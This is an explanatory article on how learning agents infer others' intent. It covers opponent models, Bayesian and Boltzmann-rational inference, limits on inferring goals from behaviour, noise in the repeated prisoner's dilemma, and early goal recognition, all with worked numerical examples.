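# Misattributed intent and flawed opponent models in learning agents

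## How does one agent infer what another wants?

Misattributed intent is the false belief that another agent intended an outcome. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a trading program or a language model that can run commands. Agents that share an environment can rarely inspect one another's goals, so each infers them from behaviour, often from very few observations. Many of the resulting mistakes are harmless. The harmful ones occur when an agent mistakes an accident, an experiment or noise for hostility, because it may then retaliate, or strike first against an attack that nobody planned.

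### Opponent models

An opponent model is an agent's internal prediction of how another agent, whether rival or partner, will act. The name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction of the other agent's next action, the class its behaviour belongs to (such as "aggressive"), or its current goal.

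The most direct approach is to predict actions by counting them. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities and estimates these from past frequencies. This is crude because behaviour usually depends on circumstances. A program that deletes files only when the disk is full looks erratic to an observer who records only the deletions. Later methods therefore keep separate counts for each situation. Albrecht and Stone describe a trade-off in how much context to include, since too little makes the predictions unreliable and too much slows learning.

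An observer with little time to learn can use type-based reasoning, which assumes that the other agent has one of several known types. Each type is a complete recipe that assigns probabilities to actions after any history. The observer gives every type a starting probability and, after each action, shifts probability towards the types that predicted it well. If the true type or something close to it is on the list, a few observations can be enough. If neither is on the list, the probabilities still add up to one, so they don't show that the list is wrong. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that the predictions of such learners converge on the truth, provided their beliefs give positive probability to everything that can actually happen.

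Predicting an agent's action is also different from knowing its goal. Plan recognition tries to infer the goal. One version, which Ramírez and Geffner proposed in 2009, keeps a goal as a candidate if an optimal plan for it would contain the actions seen so far. Most methods of this kind assume that the observed agent does not know it is being watched, which is doubtful when the agent is a rival. The observer can also use itself as the model. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), each game-playing agent ran the other's observed moves through its own decision network and searched for the goal that made those moves most likely. In a coin-collecting game, this beat every baseline that lacked the other player's true goal. The test was made easier, though, by drawing goals from a small known set and using the same kind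 of learner for both players.

Current systems are more flexible about what to predict. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods fix in advance what counts as "intent", usually the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. The next action is all that matters in rock-paper-scissors, but it is not nearly enough in chess. Their system trains four predictors (of the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards) and learns how much weight to give each in a given game. It matched or beat earlier methods across a set of games including a simple poker and a football scenario. An agent can also actively seek evidence of intent. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*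 (2026) keeps a running estimate of a person's strategy and steers the game towards moments when the person's choice will reveal their goal.

### The deleted file

Suppose two software agents, A and B, share storage, and B deletes one of A's files. A considers two explanations, that B is hostile or that B is benign and deleted the file by accident. Before the deletion, A thought there was a 5% chance that B was hostile. A also assumes that a hostile agent does harm in 60% of interactions and that a benign agent does harm by accident in 5%.

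Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words: the probability of an explanation after the evidence (the posterior) is its probability beforehand (the prior), multiplied by how strongly it predicted the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was under all the explanations together. As a formula:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{deletion}) = \frac{P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{hostile})\,P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{hostile})\,P(\text{hostile}) + P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{benign})\,P(\text{benign})}$$

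With A's numbers this is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0300}{0.0775} \approx 0.39$$

If A met 10,000 strangers once each, 500 would be hostile, and 300 of those would delete a file. Of the 9,500 benign strangers, 475 would delete a file by accident. Hostile agents would therefore account for 300 of the 775 deletions, or 39%. A single deletion raises the probability that a stranger is hostile from 5% to 39%, but an accident is still the more likely explanation.

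Now suppose A wrongly believes that benign agents cause accidents in only 1% of interactions. The same deletion gives 0.0300 / 0.0395, or about 76%. B's behavior is unchanged, but A now finds the other explanation more likely because it underestimates how often benign agents cause accidents.

The gap persists as evidence comes in. With the correct accident rate, each deletion multiplies the odds of hostility by 12 (60% over 5%), and each uneventful interaction multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% over 95%). Three quiet interactions after the deletion bring A's estimate that B is hostile back to just under its original 5%. With the mistaken accident rate of 1%, it takes five. This assumes that A waits, because if A retaliates at once, B's later behaviour will partly be a response to the retaliation.

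### Noisy rationality

A could get its 60% and 5% by counting past cases, but with a stranger there are none. The usual substitute is an assumption about how agents choose: they pick better actions more often than worse ones, without always picking the best. This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards). If Q(a) is the value of action a to the agent, then

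$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

β is the rationality parameter. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that choices are uniformly random when β = 0 and approach optimality as β grows. At intermediate values of β, the agent prefers the better option more strongly when the difference in value is larger.

To infer a goal, the observer uses the formula to calculate how probable the observed action would be under each candidate goal, then applies Bayes' rule. The result depends heavily on β, because an observer who assumes that others are highly competent treats accidents as very unlikely. Suppose B can only delete A's file or leave it alone, and β = 1. A's figures then correspond to a benign B for which deleting is worse by about 2.9 units of value, and a hostile B for which it is better by about 0.4. If A overrates B's competence and sets β = 2, with the same values,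 the predicted accident rate of a benign B drops from 5% to 0.3% and the deletion rate of a hostile B rises to 69%. After one deletion, the posterior probability that B is hostile is then 93% instead of 39%.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's stated preferences, varies β with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. The same idea would let A treat a deletion as weaker evidence of intent when the storage system is known to be unreliable. But a better-chosen β does not fix the formula's other weaknesses. The formula requires that the relative preference between two actions not depend on what else is available, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* identifies redundant actions as a case where this fails. If deleting and not deleting are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding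 a second delete command that does exactly the same thing raises the predicted probability of deletion to two thirds.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that Boltzmann rationality is also not itself a model of learning or exploration (taking actions to find out what they do). It describes a failure to optimise the true reward, and covers exploration only if β rises towards infinity over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that this sort of noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of optimal action. That seems right, and it matters for misattributed intent because a forgetful or misinformed agent makes the same "irrational" move repeatedly, and an observer that can explain errors only as random noise will soon judge malice more likely.

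### Where the errors enter

The file example has five separate places where A can go wrong, and a mistake in any one of them can be enough.

The prior is the most obvious source of error. Had A started at 20% instead of 5%, one deletion would have raised its estimate to 75%, almost exactly what the wrong accident rate produced. The accident rate is harder to get right, because A has to estimate how often harmless agents cause accidents and probably has little data on that.

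The posterior also depends on which hypotheses A considers. Suppose that, besides a hostile B and a careful B, A allows for a benign newcomer that is still trying out commands and deletes something in 30% of interactions. If A moves 10 percentage points of prior probability from the careful type to the newcomer, the posterior for hostility after one deletion falls from 39% to 29%, because a newcomer could also have made the deletion. If A leaves out the true explanation, the model is misspecified, and applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the omission. Albrecht and Stone point out that a posterior measures only relative likelihood, so a model that receives all the probability may still be almost arbitrarily incorrect. They suggest testing each model separately against the observations, as a statistician would test a hypothesis. Such a test can show that a model is wrong, but not why. If every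 model fails, they suggest falling back on a cautious default.

A has also assumed that B stays the same. If an intruder takes control of B after twenty uneventful interactions and starts deleting everything, A needs to see nine deletions in a row before it considers hostility more probable, because the old good record still counts in full. A also keeps counting B's past errors against it after B has fixed the bug that caused them. Some methods give recent observations more weight, which helps but throws evidence away. The assumption that agents don't change is still common. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues follow established practice in drawing their opponents from fixed sets of unchanging policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists policy drift as one of two basic difficulties of opponent modelling. The other is that all the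 agents are modelling each other at once, so A has to consider what B expects A to do, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

Finally, the agent needs a rule for turning its belief into action. With a posterior of 39%, an agent that acts on the most probable explanation leaves B alone, while one that acts on anything above 30% retaliates. Where to set this decision threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the example of a scowling face, which may indicate a threat or just intense concentration. In signal detection theory, treating the concentrating person as a threat is a false alarm, and treating the threatening person as harmless is a miss.

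If A retaliates after every deletion, the 10,000 strangers yield 475 false alarms and 200 misses (hostile agents that did nothing that day). If A never retaliates, it has no false alarms and 500 misses. The first policy wrongs only 5% of benign agents, but 61% of its retaliations hit benign agents because they far outnumber hostile ones.

People's threshold for treating someone as an enemy also shifts. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel made shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions about friendly and enemy targets. When the camouflage patterns were harder to make out, they were worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to shoot.

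### The prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of noise

Researchers mostly study these errors in the prisoner's dilemma, a game simpler than shared storage. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives common payoffs, with A's first. For the storage agents, cooperating could mean leaving the other's files alone, and defecting deleting them to gain space.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
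|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. When the game is repeated, a player can reward or punish what the other did before. Work on the repeated game usually adds a condition, stated in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024), that steady cooperation must give players more than taking turns exploiting each other. Here, each player gets 6 points over two rounds by cooperating and 5 by taking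 turns.

*Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of noise in repeated games. In an implementation error, a player takes a different action from the one it intended. In a perception error, the player acts as intended, but the other player observes the action wrongly. Suppose A's log records a deletion by B. B may have meant to clear its own folder and mistyped the path, or the system's nightly clean-up may have made the deletion and the log wrongly attributed it to B. A's record looks identical in both cases, but more careful behaviour by B would reduce only implementation errors.

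The 5% accident rate in the file example is an implementation error rate. An agent that intends to cooperate may fail to, for instance because it lacks the resources. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models such errors in the same way, by scaling down the probability that the agent cooperates when it intends to. A did not allow for errors in its own log. If the log wrongly records a deletion by B in 2% of the interactions where B deleted nothing, the posterior after one recorded deletion should be 32%, not 39%.

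A single error can have lasting effects. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes how one mistake between two tit-for-tat players can set them alternating between cooperation and defection, as each copies the other's last move. With the payoffs above, both drop from 3 points a round to an average of 2.5, even though neither wanted conflict.

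Tit-for-tat responds to outcomes and contains no model of intent. *Its the thought that counts* (2015) suggests that seeing the other player's intention can undo much of the damage that errors do to cooperation. Its subjects played repeated games in which errors sometimes changed their intended actions. When they could observe what the other player had intended, cooperation was about as high as in games without noise, and most subjects responded to the intention alone. But when cooperation paid little, some subjects kept punishing defections that they could see were accidents.

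## Can an agent tell an accident from a deliberate act?

An agent cannot tell an accident from a deliberate act by behaviour alone. In the file example, the deletion is consistent with both a hostile agent that plans well and a benign agent that plans badly. A knew how often hostile and benign agents delete files, but those figures already contained the assumption that benign agents usually manage to avoid doing harm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that A cannot get such an assumption from watching B, however long it watches.

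### Goals and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two hidden parts. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation according to what the agent wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The agent's policy, π, is what it does in each situation. The observer sees π and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy p(R) = π.

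An observer that knows B's whole policy π in advance can predict everything B will do, so further observation would add nothing. It still can't work out what B wants, because every reward function is consistent with that policy. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

Opposite goals also fit equally well. Suppose that a planner p with the goal R explains B's behaviour. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats any goal as p would treat its opposite. Giving the reversed planner the reversed goal cancels both changes:

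$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

For the deleted file, this gives at least three explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What B wants | How B chooses | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| A's file gone | Takes the action that serves its goal best | Deletes the file |
| A's file safe | Takes the action that serves its goal worst | Deletes the file |
| Nothing | Runs a fixed list of commands | Deletes the file |

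It is easy to imagine milder versions of the second row, though it looks silly when stated this simply. For example, a backup script that moves files onto a full disk reliably destroys the files it should protect.

The noisy-rationality formula has the same problem. It contains β and Q only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A benign B with β = 1 deletes A's file 5% of the time. A B that wants the file deleted as much as the benign B wants it kept, but has β = −1 and so tends to pick its worse option, also deletes it 5% of the time.

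Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, can't separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and reversing both adds only a few symbols to that program. The simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the agent has no goals and just does what it does, or that it wants exactly whatever it does. They are the simplest because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else.

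They also conjecture that the explanation a person would find reasonable is longer than these. Their main support is that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, it must specify how much irrelevant numbers influence what each person will pay for each product. The conjecture doesn't hold in every programming language, because program length depends on the language and someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. But the reversal argument needs only a language that can express "reverse both parts" briefly, and it is the argument that matters here because the reversal replaces a hostile B with a benign one.

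Researchers already knew of other, milder ambiguities in inferring goals from behaviour. Some make no difference to what the agent prefers, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes others. But if the agent's competence is also unknown, observing it in more environments may not help.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

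The weakest assumption of this kind that A can make is that agents get what they want more often than by chance, which in the formula means that β is positive. This rules out the mirror-image B, but not a benign B with a systematic fault, such as always confusing A's folder with its own. To deal with that case, A needs a further assumption about which faults are plausible. A's prior that only 5% of strangers are hostile is also partly an assumption about goals, because estimating that figure from past cases would require someone to decide which agents had been hostile.

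Another way to choose between explanations that fit the same behavior is to examine the agent's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

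If Alice were a program, an observer could settle the matter by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really does represent her chance of winning. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but inferring her motive from that again assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

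Inferring motives is still possible, but two observers with different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions about B from the same log. More entries won't necessarily bring them to agree.

### A counterfactual test of intent

Even if A could see B's goals and beliefs, A would still need a definition of intent, because "B meant it" is vague. Under a more precise, counterfactual definition, B intended an outcome if B would have chosen differently had its choice had no effect on that outcome.

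Let U(a) be the value that B expects from action a, and let U(a | O) be the value it expects if outcome O will happen whatever B does. Then B took action a in order to bring about O if a was its best option, but some alternative b would have been at least as good with O already settled:

$$U(a) > U(b) \quad \text{but} \quad U(b \mid O) \ge U(a \mid O)$$

Suppose B loses 1 unit of value from the effort of deleting A's file, and a hostile B gains 4 units if the file is lost. Deleting the file is then worth 3 to B, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the file were going to vanish anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 4 and deleting it still only 3. B would not delete the file in that case, which shows that it deleted the file in order to destroy it.

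Now suppose B clears out a large old folder because it gains 4 units from the disk space. A's file is in the folder, but B doesn't care about it. Clearing the folder is worth 3 to B and doing nothing is worth 0, and both figures stay the same if A's file is going to vanish anyway. B would still clear the folder in that case, so it did not intend A's loss.

The test gives the same result whether B mistyped a path or knew A's file was there and went ahead anyway. B did not intend the loss in either case, although it was careless in the second. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) relates blame roughly to blameworthiness and intention combined, so an agent can be blameworthy for harm it did not intend. The simple test also fails with mixed motives. If B wants both the disk space and A's loss, it would still delete the file if the loss were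 certain either way, so the test wrongly finds that B did not intend the loss. Holding both outcomes fixed at once corrects this error.

To apply the definition, A must know B's values and beliefs, which A cannot infer from B's behaviour alone. Experiments with repeated games avoid this difficulty by defining intention much more narrowly, as the move a player selected before noise could change it. They also fix the payoffs and assume that players want points, so the only remaining question is whether a particular move was an error.

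### The Derived Belief Strategy

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) introduces the question with a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets, in plain view of each other, when a salvo of shells arrived. It did no damage, but both sides took cover and the British began swearing at the Germans. A German soldier then climbed back up and shouted, "It is not our fault. It is that damned Prussian artillery," as an apology.

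Au and Nau argue that the apology worked because it matched the German infantry's earlier behavior. The British already had plenty of evidence that these soldiers wanted to keep the peace. An act that breaks an established pattern is more likely to be an accident than the same act from a stranger, and what happens next provides more evidence.

They turned this idea into a program for the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the Derived Belief Strategy. In their version of the game, each move has a 10% chance of flipping from cooperation to defection or the reverse, and neither player learns whether a flip has occurred. The program works as follows:

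1. It keeps a model of the other player with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each rule gives the probability that the other player will cooperate next. At the start, the rules describe tit-for-tat.
2. It looks for rules without exceptions. If the other player has responded in the same way the last few times a situation came up, the program treats that response as certain.
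3. When a move breaks one of these learned rules, the program marks the rule as violated but keeps using it. It goes on playing as though the other player had not changed.
4. It counts further violations of the rule. If the other player follows the rule again, the count returns to zero, and the program in effect treats the deviation as noise.
5. If the count passes a threshold, the program decides that the other player's behaviour has really changed. It then begins to learn a new set of rules, and uses the old ones as a stopgap until they stop working. In the most successful version the threshold was 4.

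The program looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the move with the highest expected score, assuming its current model will stay correct.

When a situation has no reliable rule, the program uses an average that gives more weight to recent rounds. Au and Nau explain why this average is not enough by itself. Each observation counts 0.75 times as much as one from the following round, so after a long run of cooperation, a single accidental defection lowers the estimated probability of cooperation from about 100% to about 75%. Several errors close together can distort the estimate enough to change what the program does.

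Errors close together are also more common than they seem. With 10% noise, there is only a 1% chance that errors will affect both of two given consecutive moves, but a game of 200 rounds offers 199 chances for this to happen. To calculate the total, let $X_i$ be the probability of at least one such pair in i rounds, p the error rate and q = 1 − p. Then

$$X_i = qX_{i-1} + p\,(p + qX_{i-2})$$

with $X_0 = X_1 = 0$. Either the latest move is correct, and any pair must lie in the earlier rounds, or it is an error, and then the move before it was either also an error or correct. For 200 rounds the result is 84%. The chance of three errors in a row is 16%, and of four in a row 1.8%. A strategy that forgives one defection but retaliates after two in a row will therefore retaliate against an accident in most long games.

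Au and Nau entered nine versions of the Derived Belief Strategy in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition, in which 165 programs played one another in games of 200 rounds. Seven versions finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The two programs above it each had 19 helpers, which recognised their leader by its opening moves and then sacrificed their own scores to raise its score. Including the helpers, those two teams averaged 380 and 352 points a game, while the best version of the Derived Belief Strategy averaged 408.

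The table compares that version with two simpler strategies. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. The percentages cover games against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams, and the scores cover all games.

| | Both cooperate | It cooperates, other defects | It defects, other cooperates | Both defect | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 388.2 |
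| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 388.4 |
| Derived Belief Strategy | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 408.0 |

Tit-for-two-tats was about as forgiving as the Derived Belief Strategy and kept up cooperation just as well, but other programs exploited it more often.

How much noise detection contributed is less certain. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, a chapter on the same program, Au and Nau (2006) report that they also entered a learning program without noise detection, which came around 30th in three runs of the tournament and around 70th in the other two. That supports their explanation, although the learning program also had its own method of forgiving, so noise detection was not the only difference. The nine versions of the noise-detecting program also played one another, and most of them cooperated, which must have raised their scores a little.

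### What waiting costs

A program that waits for more evidence loses points when the change in its opponent's behaviour is real. The tournament used the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, so the program loses 1 point for each extra round it tolerates a defector. It can lose far more by retaliating against an accident. If that leads to permanent mutual defection, each player gets 1 point a round instead of 3, so with 100 rounds left each loses 200 points. Au and Nau found that cooperation was hard to restore once both sides were defecting, and judged it worth losing a few points to avoid that.

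How many harmful acts an agent can safely observe before it responds depends on how much harm each one does. A single defection in the prisoner's dilemma does little harm, so a program can wait until it has seen five. But a storage agent that waits for five deletions may lose all its files in the meantime.

Waiting also lets an agent get away with occasional cheating. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. Their program can't distinguish these defections from noise. If the hypocrite defects at random and no more often than accidents occur, no other observer that sees only the moves can distinguish them either. An apology wouldn't show that a defection was accidental, because a hypocrite can apologise too. Au and Nau doubt that any communication protocol could reliably identify accidents between agents that don't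 fully trust each other.

The approach relies on partners that behave consistently. Many strategies in the prisoner's dilemma do, but if a partner often chooses at random, the program has no firm rules for detecting deviations. Even a correct verdict shows only that the partner's behaviour has changed. The program has no concept of hostility, so it can't distinguish a hostile partner from one that is still learning and changes its behaviour without meaning any harm.

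### Inferring how much a partner cares

The Derived Belief Strategy predicts its partner's actions without modelling the motives behind them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers how much its partner values other players' payoffs. It does this using theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends.

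The agent considers three main types of partner. A selfish player values only its own payoff. An altruistic player values everyone's payoff as much as its own. A reciprocator values its own payoff in full, and values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a reciprocator. For player i, with payoff $R_i$ and a belief $B_{ij}$ that player j is a reciprocator, the value of an outcome is

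$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij} R_j$$

After each action, the agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It assumes that every type picks the option it values most, with a small probability of error. In simulations that contain only the three main types, it starts with a 50% belief that a stranger is a reciprocator and 25% for each of the other two types.

One of the games that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use shows how this works. A player can pay 1 point to give another player 3 points, or keep the point. Suppose that Alice meets Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, and keeps her point. A selfish Alice would do this on purpose. An altruist or a reciprocator would do it only by mistake. What Bob should believe depends on the error rate and on their history together:

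| Situation | Bob's belief that Alice is selfish | Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting, 2.5% errors | 93% | 5% | Keeps |
| First meeting, 30% errors | 44% | 38% | Gives |
| Long good history, 2.5% errors | 28% | 69% | Gives |

The last row assumes that before the refusal, Bob was 95% sure that Alice was a reciprocator, with 4% for altruistic and 1% for selfish. Bob loses 1 point by giving and expects to gain 3 points times his belief that she is a reciprocator, so he gives whenever that belief is above one third. Au and Nau programmed in a number of defections to tolerate, which is unnecessary here. Bob tolerates more when accidents are common or when he has good reason to trust Alice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that he is least forgiving at the start of a relationship.

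Bob also has to allow for what Alice believes about him. If he kept his own point in the previous round, a reciprocating Alice might now refuse because she thinks he is selfish. Bob could then infer much less about her from the refusal. Working out what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks could go on forever, so the agent assumes that both players draw the same conclusions from whatever they both saw.

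Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in evolutionary simulations, where types that score well become more common. At an error rate of 2.5%, it became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. In games of nine rounds, it did better than selfish players at any error rate below 30%. Classic strategies for the prisoner's dilemma stopped sustaining cooperation when the error rate exceeded 10%.

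It was much more sensitive to misperception. In a version where players met only once but could watch everyone else's games, cooperation survived with more than 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5% or more of what they saw. This sensitivity comes from the shortcut, because after a misperception Alice and Bob have seen different things, but each still assumes that the other saw the same.

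The Bayesian Reciprocator chooses among the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open by assuming that every agent picks its best option apart from random errors. It would therefore soon mistake an altruist that always forgot to give for a selfish agent. The simulations also made the task easier by giving the agent the true error rate and a list that included every type in the population.

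Unlike Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, which needs one game with fixed options, played many times, the Bayesian Reciprocator can carry what it learns from one game to another. Most of the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues never repeated a decision, so the agent had to judge partners by the costs and benefits of what they chose. But the Bayesian Reciprocator treats each partner's type as permanent, while the Derived Belief Strategy assumes that partners will change. The 2025 simulations did not include the Derived Belief Strategy, so there is no direct comparison of how well the two tell accidents from deliberate acts.

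### What people do when they can see intentions

Both programs have to infer the intended move. In *It's the thought that counts*, the experiment mentioned earlier, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) examined what people do when they can see it. They divided 338 people into three groups. In two of the groups, each choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being flipped. One of these groups saw both what their partner had chosen and what had actually happened, while the other saw only what had happened. The third group played without errors. After every round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

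A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8, depending on the session. The table shows how often subjects cooperated in their last four games.

| Benefit to the partner | Intentions visible | No errors | Intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 8 points | 75% | 78% | 59% |

The differences between visible and hidden intentions are statistically significant, but the gap between 60% and 49% is not. When a partner's choice differed from the actual result, subjects' next move matched the choice 82% of the time.

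To find out which strategies people were using, Rand and colleagues estimated the mix of 17 possible strategies that best explained the data. Strategies that ignored accidental outcomes made up 77% of the mix when the benefit was low and 69% when it was high. With the low benefit, about 15% of subjects held both accidental and deliberate defections against their partners. With the high benefit, about 19% forgave partners whose attempt to defect had accidentally turned into cooperation. Experience didn't make people rely less on outcomes.

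Subjects who could not see intentions behaved rather like Au and Nau's program. When the benefit was high, 81% of their cooperative strategies waited for more than one defection before punishing, compared with 59% when intentions were visible. Rand and colleagues think people used the extra rounds to work out what their partners had meant. This difference did not appear when the benefit was low.

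The wording of the instructions also affected how deliberate an act seemed. In a follow-up with 96 people, one group read that the computer might change a player's choice. The other read that players were choosing between two lotteries, which had the same odds. Both groups rated how intentional a bad result was on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group's average was 2.3 and the second's was 3.3.

Subjects in the main experiment could rely completely on the intentions they were shown, because the computer recorded each choice before any error. An agent's report of its own intentions might be false. The experiment still shows that knowing intentions can change which strategy does better. When the benefit was low and intentions were hidden, always defecting had the highest expected payoff, earning 3.7 points against 2.4 for tit-for-tat. With the same payoffs and error rate but visible intentions,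 always defecting earned 4.1 points, while a version of tit-for-tat that responded only to intentions earned 5.5.

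## How early can a goal be recognised from incomplete observations?

An observer can recognise an agent's goal only once the agent does something that would make less sense under a different goal. Until then, the observer's belief about the goal is its prior. In the prisoner's dilemma, every move either helps or harms the other player, but most behaviour consists of longer plans whose first steps could serve several goals. For example, someone walking down an office corridor may be heading for the kitchen or the server room.

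### Planning in reverse

A planning program takes a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Goal recognition does the reverse, inferring the goal from some of the actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) showed in *Plan Recognition as Planning* that ordinary planning programs can do this with small changes. Their method judged each goal only by its optimal plans, so a single wasted step could eliminate every goal, including the true one.

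A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced this yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For each goal G, a planning program now calculates two costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them is

$$\Delta(G) = c(G, O) - c(G, \text{not } O)$$

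and the probability of the observations under that goal is

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G)}}$$

where β again measures how strongly the agent prefers cheaper plans. If the observed actions lie on a cheapest route to the goal, Δ is zero or negative and the probability is at least one half. If they are a detour, Δ is positive and the probability drops. Bayes' rule then combines these figures with the priors.

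In one example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals, A to F, without taking the shortest path. The 2009 version would reject all six goals. The 2010 version favours A, B and C at first, then C and D, and settles on the true goal, E, only after step 11.

### The charger and the parts rack

Suppose robots A and B share a workshop laid out as a grid. A charger and a rack holding A's parts are both three rows up from B, the charger three columns to its left and the rack three columns to its right. B is harmless if its goal is the charger, but it will take A's parts if its goal is the rack. B moves up three cells and then right three cells, and each one-cell move costs 1.

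The table uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1. The evidence ratio is the probability of B's moves if its goal is the rack, divided by their probability if its goal is the charger.

| B's moves so far | Δ for charger | Δ for rack | Evidence ratio | Posterior for rack, 5% prior | Posterior for rack, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Up 3, right 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 18% | 81% |
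| Up 3, right 2 | 4 | 0 | 28 | 59% | 97% |
| Up 3, right 3 (at the rack) | 6 | 0 | 202 | 91% | 99.5% |

A learns nothing from B's first three moves. They go straight up, and both goals have a shortest route of six moves that starts this way, so Δ is zero for both and the posterior equals the prior. An observer that started out suspicious therefore stays suspicious, although B has given it no reason to be. The first move to the right is informative because it would lengthen a trip to the charger from six moves to eight. If A starts with a prior of 5% on the rack, it considers the rack more likely than the charger only when B is one cell away from the rack.

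The layout determines how soon evidence arrives. If the rack stood six rows straight ahead of B, the same three upward moves would raise a 5% prior to 8.5%, because any other route to the rack would take two extra moves.

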